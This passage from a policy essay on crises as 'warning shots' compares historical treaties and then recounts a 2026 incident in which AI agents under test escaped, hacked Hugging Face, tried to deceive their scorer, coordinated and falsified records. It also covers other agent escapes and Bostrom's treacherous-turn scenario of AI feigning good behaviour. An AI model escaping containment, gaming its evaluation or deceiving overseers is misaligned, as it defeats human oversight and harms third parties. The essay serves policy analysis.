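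Kingdon's three streams therefore fit Sputnik as well as they fit the *Exxon Valdez*. For Sputnik, the ready-made policy happened to be a bigger research programme, and the event alarmed Americans because a rival had pulled ahead. They could respond by catching up, which did not require Soviet consent.

The ozone hole, by contrast, led to an agreement. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for the next decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with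 1990 levels.

Much of the work came before the discovery of the ozone hole. The United Nations Environment Programme had been running negotiations for years, and in March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs but created a forum for negotiating them. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created the demand, and it stopped opposing international limits. Secretary of State George Shultz then helped win over an administration that generally disliked regulation.

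*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and economic arrangements that dealt with who would pay. Some of those economic arrangements came after the signing. The 1987 text only required countries to halve their use of CFCs, which made it easier to sign quickly. Governments tightened it later and added a fund for developing countries in 1990.

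*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) contrasts ozone with climate change, where scientists also largely agree on the problem but governments still find it hard to act. One likely reason is that a handful of companies made CFCs and could expect to profit from replacing them, whereas fossil fuels powered most of the world economy.

### How long agreement took

The simplest way to compare crises is to count the days until governments reached an agreement. By the usual dates, the test ban took 281 days, the Chernobyl conventions 153 and the INF Treaty 1,488. Other reasonable dates give very different counts.

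| Counted from | Counted to | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 1962: Khrushchev agrees to remove the missiles | 5 August 1963: test ban signed | 281 |
| 28 October 1962 | 20 June 1963: hotline agreed | 235 |
| 31 October 1958: test-ban talks open | 5 August 1963 | 1,739 |
| 26 April 1986: Chernobyl explosion | 26 September 1986: accident conventions adopted | 153 |
| 26 April 1986 | 17 June 1994: Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted | 2,974 |
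| 11 November 1983: Able Archer ends | 8 December 1987: INF Treaty signed | 1,488 |
| 11 March 1985: Gorbachev takes office | 8 December 1987 | 1,002 |

The end date depends on which agreement is counted as the response to the crisis. Chernobyl looks like the fastest case if the count stops when governments agreed to warn one another, and the slowest in the table if it stops when they accepted rules to prevent accidents. Cuba and the war scare look alike if the count stops at the first small agreement, because the hotline and its 1984 upgrade each came about eight months after the alarm.

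The choice of start date causes as much trouble. The pandemic agreement took 1,266 days from the decision to negotiate to adoption, which is the count people use when they say it took over three years. It took 1,937 days if the count starts on 30 January 2020, when WHO declared an international emergency. The figure for the test ban runs to signature rather than adoption, and the pandemic agreement has not yet been signed.

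Subtracting the date of a crisis from the date of an agreement also assumes that the crisis led to the agreement, which is doubtful for Able Archer. Crises that produced no agreement have no end date, so any average of these figures describes only the successes. The figures are most useful for ruling out possibilities. For example, the Chernobyl negotiators did not have to write their two conventions from scratch, and 153 days would hardly have been enough time to do so.

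### Norman's five conditions

Ben Norman, who writes on AI governance, compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19. He concluded that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions already hold:

- An established institution has the expertise to draft a treaty and the standing to bring governments together.
- The evidence about what caused the event is clear.
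- The damage crosses borders, which gives several countries a direct stake.
- Political interests are aligned well enough to overcome the usual rivalry.
- A technical or policy solution is available.

The table shows how all nine crises score on these conditions. The scores are judgements about the situation in the months around each crisis, and several are debatable.

| Crisis | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Solution ready | What followed |
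|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Faster competition |
| Cuba, 1962 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Hotline and limited test ban |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Domestic reform |
| War scare, 1983 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | INF Treaty, four years later |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Montreal Protocol |
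| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two accident conventions |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No treaty |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Voluntary plan |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Agreement not yet open for signature |

Chernobyl meets every condition and produced the fastest binding agreement. This only weakly supports the scheme, because Norman drew the conditions partly from Chernobyl.

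The Cuban missile crisis is the clearest exception to the "harm across borders" condition. It did no such harm, yet it helped to produce a treaty in nine months. The United States and the Soviet Union were both exposed to the same possible war, so "shared exposure" might be a better condition. It would also help to explain Covid-19, which reached every country but left rich ones able to buy vaccines first, and Sputnik, which frightened only one side. But it does not explain 1983, when both sides were just as exposed as in 1962 and the arms talks collapsed.

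The Norwegian rocket is a different kind of problem because it scores exactly the same as Cuba but led to no treaty. The two governments had channels for giving notice of launches and were on reasonable terms, and better notice was an obvious remedy. The scheme does not measure how severe a scare is, how long it lasts or how many people know about it. The Cuban crisis kept much of the world afraid for days, while the rocket alarm was over in minutes.

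Four of the conditions do poorly at separating the successes from the failures. Among the failures, Three Mile Island and Fukushima had a suitable institution and a clear cause, and Covid-19 had an institution and harm across borders. The Montreal Protocol was a success, but governments signed it while the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute. Results from research flights that firmly tied the hole to chlorine came out two weeks later.

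Aligned interests separate the cases much better. Both crises with a plain "yes" in that column led to binding agreements. Of those with a "no", only the war scare has so far led to one, and that came after the Soviet leadership had changed. But an agreement is usually the best evidence that interests were aligned, so the condition nearly restates the outcome. In April 1963, when the test-ban talks looked dead, an American official might well have written "no" in the Cuban row.

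Nine cases are also far too few for the number of conditions. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, or 243 if "partly" is allowed as a third answer. Nor are the cases independent, since operators built on the response to Three Mile Island after Chernobyl, and Chernobyl may have affected the INF Treaty. Norman selected well-documented cases that people often cite in debates about AI, which is sensible for an essay but does not make them representative. He presents the conditions as a rough map of what might matter, and they are useful for that, but they cannot be used to estimate a probability.

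*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, uses different cases to identify four factors. Two of them, institutional pathways and aligned incentives, largely match two of Norman's conditions. The third is framing, meaning whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or a larger threat. The fourth is authority that others accept as legitimate, which lets someone act quickly without the usual vetoes. Framing helps explain the Sputnik case, in which the admiral's version did not prevail.

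Their cases suggest why harm across borders matters in only some crises. In the financial crisis of 2008, banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, and officials understood roughly how the crisis was spreading. Governments responded with stricter rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board, which grew out of an existing forum. Poorer countries had little say in the result. The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 also crossed borders, infecting more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and costing around $8 billion. It led to stronger national cyber agencies and clearer norms for state behaviour, but no treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that crises guarantee neither progress nor good policy.

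### Fear and nuclear learning

Neither list includes what leaders felt, although this may be the main difference between Cuba and the Norwegian rocket. The political scientist Michael Cohen has made the fullest case that fear itself produces restraint. His *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015) begins with laboratory studies in which people who had seen frightening images, such as snakes or the September 11 attacks, took fewer risks afterwards. The effect depends on people believing they have some but not complete control over the danger, because they see no point in being careful if they feel helpless and no need for it if they feel fully in control.

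Cohen applies this to leaders who have recently acquired nuclear weapons. In his account, they often try to use the weapons to get their way, cause a crisis, and become more cautious after believing that nuclear war was hours or days away. He argues that reading about the danger does not have the same effect. Cohen's book *When Proliferation Causes Peace* develops the argument, and the article *Fear and loathing* tests it on Khrushchev and Mao Zedong using translated archival sources.

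Khrushchev fits the theory well. In Cohen's view, he made nuclear threats over Berlin without ever fearing that war was imminent. In October 1962 he did fear it, and in December he said it would have been "insane not to have been scared". After the crisis he tolerated the situation in West Berlin, did not try to put missiles back in Cuba, and made concessions in the test-ban talks. His offer of inspections that December came when the theory would predict it.

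In 1969, after Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet force on a disputed river island, Mao came to expect a Soviet nuclear strike. Senior leaders left Beijing, and that October Chinese missile forces went on their highest alert because Mao feared that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators might be cover for an attack. The two governments then agreed on measures to prevent further clashes, and China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since.

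Cohen's third case is General Pervez Musharraf, who ruled Pakistan during a long military standoff with India in 2001 and 2002. In late May 2002, he feared nuclear war and hardly slept. Pakistan later turned to secret diplomacy over Kashmir, which both countries claim, and deaths in the fighting there fell steadily.

Cohen considers several other explanations. The military balance barely changed when these leaders became more cautious, and they had nuclear weapons both before and after, so neither alone explains the change. His argument is less convincing for Pakistan, because the United States was pressing Musharraf to restrain militants at the same time. Cohen admits the two influences are hard to separate, but argues that Musharraf conceded little of substance to American pressure.

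Fear is also hard to measure. To gauge Musharraf's fear, Cohen relies partly on Pakistani newspapers, which gave the crisis about eight times as much coverage in the last week of May 2002 as they had given the attack on India's parliament the previous December. The coverage shows how prominent the crisis was, but it is only indirect evidence of how Musharraf felt. Researchers risk inferring fear from the restraint it is supposed to explain.

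Even if Cohen is right, restraint in a crisis is not the same as arms control. A frightened leader may stop making threats and still order more missiles, as the Soviet build-up after Cuba suggests. The theory does help explain 1983, though. If Simon Miles is right that Soviet leaders never expected an attack during Able Archer, they had no such fright to learn from, and Soviet policy did not soften much until Gorbachev.

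Others have studied the lessons themselves as "nuclear learning." In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) divided the superpowers' nuclear relationship into five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and each side's force structure. He found more learning in some areas than in others. This fits what happened after the Cuban missile crisis, when the two governments quickly improved their communications but did nothing to limit their missiles.

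In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) distinguishes learning facts from drawing inferences. Leaders who know exactly what a nuclear explosion does can still disagree about policy. One may conclude that governments must abolish the weapons, another that each side needs forces that give nobody a reason to strike first, and a third that superiority is worth having. Knopf argues that cooperation becomes more likely when leaders in different countries draw similar conclusions.

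Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, write that India and Pakistan took "different and exaggerated lessons" from their 2001–2002 standoff. India concluded that a long mobilisation could force changes in Pakistani policy, and later developed Cold Start, a doctrine for limited attacks at short notice. Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India. Both may have given themselves too much credit, because outside intervention, mostly American, helped to end almost all of their crises. Relations improved from 2003 until the terrorist attacks on Mumbai in 2008.

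Leaders can also learn without a crisis. Knopf's earlier research found that the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals pushed Reagan into arms talks sooner than he had intended, and may have brought out his dislike of nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, protests against fallout led the Eisenhower administration to prioritize a test ban, though it had preferred other ideas. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the terms, but they could help again when a president needed votes in the Senate.

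## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the political response

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They accessed some of the company's internal data and login credentials. No human had directed them to do this. Ten weeks after OpenAI admitted the models were its own, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response.

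### July: two disclosures and a letter

Hugging Face announced the breach first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent (software that carries out a long task by itself) had run the intrusion from start to finish, but did not identify whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

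OpenAI said its security team discovered the activity. But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* relayed a Reuters account in which sources said that OpenAI had noticed nothing until after the FBI heard about the intrusion. Officials raised the delay in each of the letters they sent to the company in early August.

Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, pointed out that no existing policy on advanced AI would have required anyone to tell the public, or even a government agency, about the breach. The Trump administration had recently begun to insist on safety tests before companies released their most powerful models, but this breach happened during testing inside a company. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed regularly running the same tests on the best models that companies use internally. Hugging Face detected the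 intrusion itself, much as Sweden had detected Chernobyl's fallout, but the public learned who was responsible because OpenAI chose to say so.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing progress (text reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

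The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to wanted only the option to pause later. They argued that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. In Kingdon's terms, they had a problem and some political support but no ready-made policy, because the tools they wanted did not yet exist.

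### August: letters, a subpoena and an outside review

On 3 August two groups of officials wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Fifteen Republican state attorneys general sent a much harsher letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), accusing OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of documents and to protect whistleblowers.

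They also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it ran the tests safely. A pause would make another escape less likely, but the company and the government would know less about what new models can do, since OpenAI uses these tests to measure the danger.

A week later, Rep. Greg Casar's office announced a third letter (*Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026), in which the Texas Democrat and other members of Congress complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and Casar called the reply insufficient because the logs were still missing. A company can refuse when members of Congress ask for documents in a letter, but OpenAI could not simply ignore the subpoena that the Alabama Attorney General (2026) had issued on 24 August.

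OpenAI did let three outside researchers examine its records for six days: two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Before the review, many observers had assumed that the agents were simply stealing the answers to a test, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The researchers found that the agents could already work out the answers, and that most of those attacking Hugging Face were trying to learn how to deceive the program that would score them. The agents had coordinated with one another and falsified records of their work. A few briefly considered alerting a human, but none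 did. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, had read the evidence and wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which is an impression rather than a measurement.

On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot to us all" in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged the companies to coordinate on slowing development, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

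### September: a resignation, pledges and blocked bills

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His post went viral. The next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had reached real outside systems during a test.

Company leaders then went further than the July statement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) record in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to slow down and promising outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but promised nothing similar. Within days, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies,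 alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, after reports that its agents had also got into or probed government websites. Three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

Members of Congress had several competing proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing Senate and House leaders for a vote on their own bill. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, had the narrowest proposal, a bill requiring a "kill switch" that the companies themselves controlled. The Express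 Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) names it as the AI Emergency Button Act.

On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass his AI kill switch bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). A Republican objection also stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection shows little about how a full vote would have gone. The lack of a date for a full vote, already noted in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), is better evidence that the bills were in trouble.

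The White House preferred an agreement with the companies. Earlier in September Trump had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax". On the 29th he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire independent auditors and let an independent committee review the auditors' findings.

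The next day Hawley chaired a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI". Altman declined an invitation to appear. METR testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them helped compromise Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots."

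Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems cause. Other senators worried about falling behind China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let uncontrolled AI agents loose in its economy.

### October and November: a task force, an election and a British proposal

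In early October Trump launched a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the end of January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent incidents. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training or testing of advanced agents. The agencies advised developers to limit what agents can reach and to put monitoring systems outside the agents' control.

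On the same day, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could ask a court to block a model only if there was an imminent and foreseeable danger that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do damage worth $1 billion. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Hugging Face breach would have been far below the threshold for harm. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's law on advanced AI. Anthropic said it would revise that part and reconsider the thresholds.

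Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

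### What is binding in December 2026

California passed the clearest new laws. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which sets up one for registering AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, more than a year before the breach, so the first laws to pass after it were already written, as they were after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

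| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama subpoena to OpenAI | 24 August | Binding, but only requires information |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | 9 September | Binding state law |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | October | Binding, but only require information |
| Slowdown pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | 12 September | Voluntary |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary |
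| Ten federal practices for incidents | 16 October | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act and the Senate bills | Various | Pending, and lapse in January unless passed |
| Lawsuits over the breach and the slowdown | September | Pending |
| Super Intelligence Force assessment | Announced in October | Pending |
| Manchester Compact | 30 November | Proposed |

The binding measures deal with information and auditing. None stops a company from training a more powerful model or from testing one as OpenAI did in July. Two cases could change that for OpenAI. Florida is seeking to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has asked a California court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the nonprofit's suit completely without merit.

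A company can drop a voluntary commitment or decide for itself whether the commitment applies. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July breach may have reached that level. By the end of July, OpenAI had not said whether it agreed.

### Why this incident and not the earlier ones

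AI systems had taken part in serious attacks for months before July, but few people outside the security field paid much attention. Digital Spirits' August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* collects five cases.

The best-known case is from November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code software to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. The report made front pages, but the story had faded by the new year. In Washington it led to little more than a House hearing, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, which also covered other subjects.

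An earlier attack did far more harm than the Hugging Face breach by any ordinary measure. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. AI did about three-quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims, and took administrative control of the system that runs one state's computers.

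In a related attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Claude identified the industrial control systems as a target although the attackers had shown no interest in them. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed, deep inside a 244-page document, that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that appeared to run without human help. Even many AI policy specialists missed that report.

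The essay offers two explanations for the different reaction to OpenAI's breach. The first is that an AI escaping from a laboratory makes a good story, familiar from science fiction. The second is that the AI companies themselves told people the event mattered, whereas small security firms had reported the Mexican case. The timing of the July disclosures fits the second explanation. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that the breach was apparently one of the first attacks led by an AI agent, but officials in Washington did not begin writing letters until OpenAI had identified itself.

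However, the Chinese campaign does not fit this theory well, because Anthropic publicised it prominently and the attention still did not last. A company's emphasis may draw attention to an incident at first without sustaining it.

Another difference is that, apart from the Mythos escape, someone presumably wanted each of the other attacks to happen. Officials could treat the Chinese campaign as espionage and the Mexican one as crime, and governments already have agencies and laws for both. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face, so the obvious question was whether the company could control its models. The Mythos escape raised the same question, but unlike that escape, the July breach had a victim who could complain, and state prosecutors could subpoena the company responsible because it was American.

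The July breach also led people to look for similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its records and found three, and Meta disclosed one on 6 August. By the time The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* appeared, METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results. So many cases close together were harder to dismiss as flukes. No comparable series of widely known incidents followed the Chinese campaign.

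### How much the breach itself changed

The August letters from officials, the Alabama subpoena, the METR review and the nonprofit's lawsuit all mention the breach, and none would have happened without it. How much the breach contributed to the larger political changes is harder to establish.

Pressure for a slowdown had been building since the spring. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces it to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed how good its unreleased Mythos model was at finding security flaws, and to 4 June, when the company called for an internationally coordinated way to pause development. The government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but it was about AI systems that build their own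 successors, as was Anthropic's June warning. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that many people probably had a general unease with several causes. The breach probably brought signatures and press coverage to an idea already in circulation.

The breach does seem to have affected Altman. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. But he also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the employees' statement and that he had discussed pacing with the White House, so he too may have been moving toward pacing before the breach.

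In September, Coxon's resignation may have mattered more than the breach. Hawley opened his investigation into the breach on 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but only two days after Coxon's post. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that lawmakers appeared to be responding to Coxon as well. Amodei's essay followed two days later. But the breach and the METR review had just made the danger Coxon described easier to believe, and a similar resignation a year earlier might have attracted much less notice.

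The incidents involving government websites were a more immediate cause of OpenAI's September training pause than the July breach. They were still partly connected to the breach, because by then the companies were searching their records for similar cases and were under pressure to publish what they found. The breach's largest effect may therefore have been indirect, by making public incidents that would otherwise have stayed private.

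The election is the hardest to connect to the breach. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their vote. But the question combined fear of AI with local objections to data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water. No comparable question was asked before July, so the poll cannot show that the breach changed anyone's mind. Voters may have turned to the Democrats for many other reasons.

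### Was the event minor, or spun?

People arguably made too much of the breach. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that would normally stop its models from hacking, and had told them to look for advanced attacks. OpenAI says the models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow test and were not pursuing any wider goal. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and data.

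The companies also had something to gain. Altman was in Washington that week to push for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model, and in its announcement the company invited security teams to apply for access to its technology. Hugging Face's business is built on openness, and its chief executive said the breach proved that AI safety needs it. Some investors argued that the talk of a slowdown was regulatory capture, in which leading companies seek rules that hold back smaller rivals and freely available models.

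Anthropic's draft bill gives this suspicion some support, since it would have replaced stricter state rules with a federal law that its critics considered weak. But a company's wish to shape regulation is weak evidence of how serious the breach was. The most damaging facts were also missing from OpenAI's first announcement, and a company trying to advertise its models would be unlikely to choose them. Reuters reported that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack, the METR and Redwood researchers described the deception, and The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing.

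The independent evidence has limits too. OpenAI decided what the researchers could see, and six days was too little time to cover everything. The researchers left out a later episode in which agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, to help analyse the transcripts, and said they could not rule out that it had misled them. Platformer's author, who thinks the evidence supports a slowdown, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

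The attorneys general instead saw the event as serious but blamed ordinary negligence by a company that put profits first. On this view, the remedy is liability and better security at OpenAI, and nobody needs to negotiate with China. This interpretation is the easiest to act on because the laws and prosecutors already exist.

### Has the window closed?

On 16 September, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the session after them. Two weeks later, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that bipartisan talks had stalled. They were right about the autumn, but their claim concerned only one Congress, which had a few working weeks left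 and whose unfinished bills lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027.

The new majority may reopen the window. Many incoming Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies, but they have not agreed on how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who supports a joint committee of both houses. Schumer has not given his view.

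The Democrats will also have only 56 votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, they would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. He has promised not to hinder the industry's growth "in any way", so a law that binds AI companies would need either his consent or the support of many Republicans. Republicans are divided on this, with Hawley and Kennedy willing and Paul opposed.

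States have fewer obstacles. In November, Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in Iowa, Kansas and Texas. Those three states had signed the August letter, and their new attorneys general will decide whether to pursue OpenAI.

By 5 December, 137 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and Burnham's compact was five days old. Within 137 days of Chernobyl, government experts had already turned the existing guidelines into two conventions. The compact's part on disclosing incidents comes closest to what governments accepted in 1986, and it would fill the gap that Toner identified in July.

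## Whether a warning shot will come before it is too late

The Hugging Face breach was a warning shot in the broad sense, because it made loss of control vivid to officials and did no irreversible harm. But the models involved were far from able to take control from people, and it is still disputed whether systems that could do so would give any warning. The main reasons for doubt long predate the incidents of 2026.

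### The case for doubt

The argument has three premises:

1. An AI system that has goals its developers would not allow, and understands its situation, has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to win.
2. AI may pass quickly from being too weak to do serious harm to being too strong to stop.
3. No sign short of disaster will make people agree that the danger is near.

A clear and survivable warning may not come in time. There may be no such event if AI systems hide their aims and progress is fast. An event may also happen without settling the debate if people cannot agree on the signs.

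The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the behaviour in the first premise the "treacherous turn". *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario that begins with years of driverless trucks crashing and military drones killing the wrong people. Accidents become rarer as engineers make the systems smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer, which is true of every system they have seen. Researchers then test a much more general system in an isolated environment, where it behaves better with each improvement. They let it out, and it turns on them because it can now succeed. They could not have told from its good behaviour in tests whether it shared their aims or was waiting for a chance to turn on them.

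The system need not have planned this from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy is helpful and earns money, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. Earlier tests would have found no plot because there was none. Bostrom also suggests that a system might malfunction on purpose if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It could choose a reassuring kind of failure, so that they drew the wrong lesson and trusted the next system more.

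The second premise is that harm does not grow in proportion to ability. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) does not destroy a tenth of the planet. There may be no stage at which systems are frightening but still easy to stop. The supplement concludes that any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence.

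Fast AI progress makes it more likely that no failed takeover attempt will serve as a warning, but the same could happen with gradual progress. To take over, a system would need to be able to win, to deceive its overseers and to judge whether it could win yet. If deception and judgement matured first, there would be no failed attempts to learn from, because no system would try before it could win.

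### Why there may be no fire alarm

The third premise comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an essay about how people react to ambiguous danger. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. Each person looked to the others to see whether there was an emergency, and saw people trying to look calm.

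Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, thinks fire alarms work because they make it socially safe to react. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, would have no equivalent. There would be warning signs, but someone could always explain them away.

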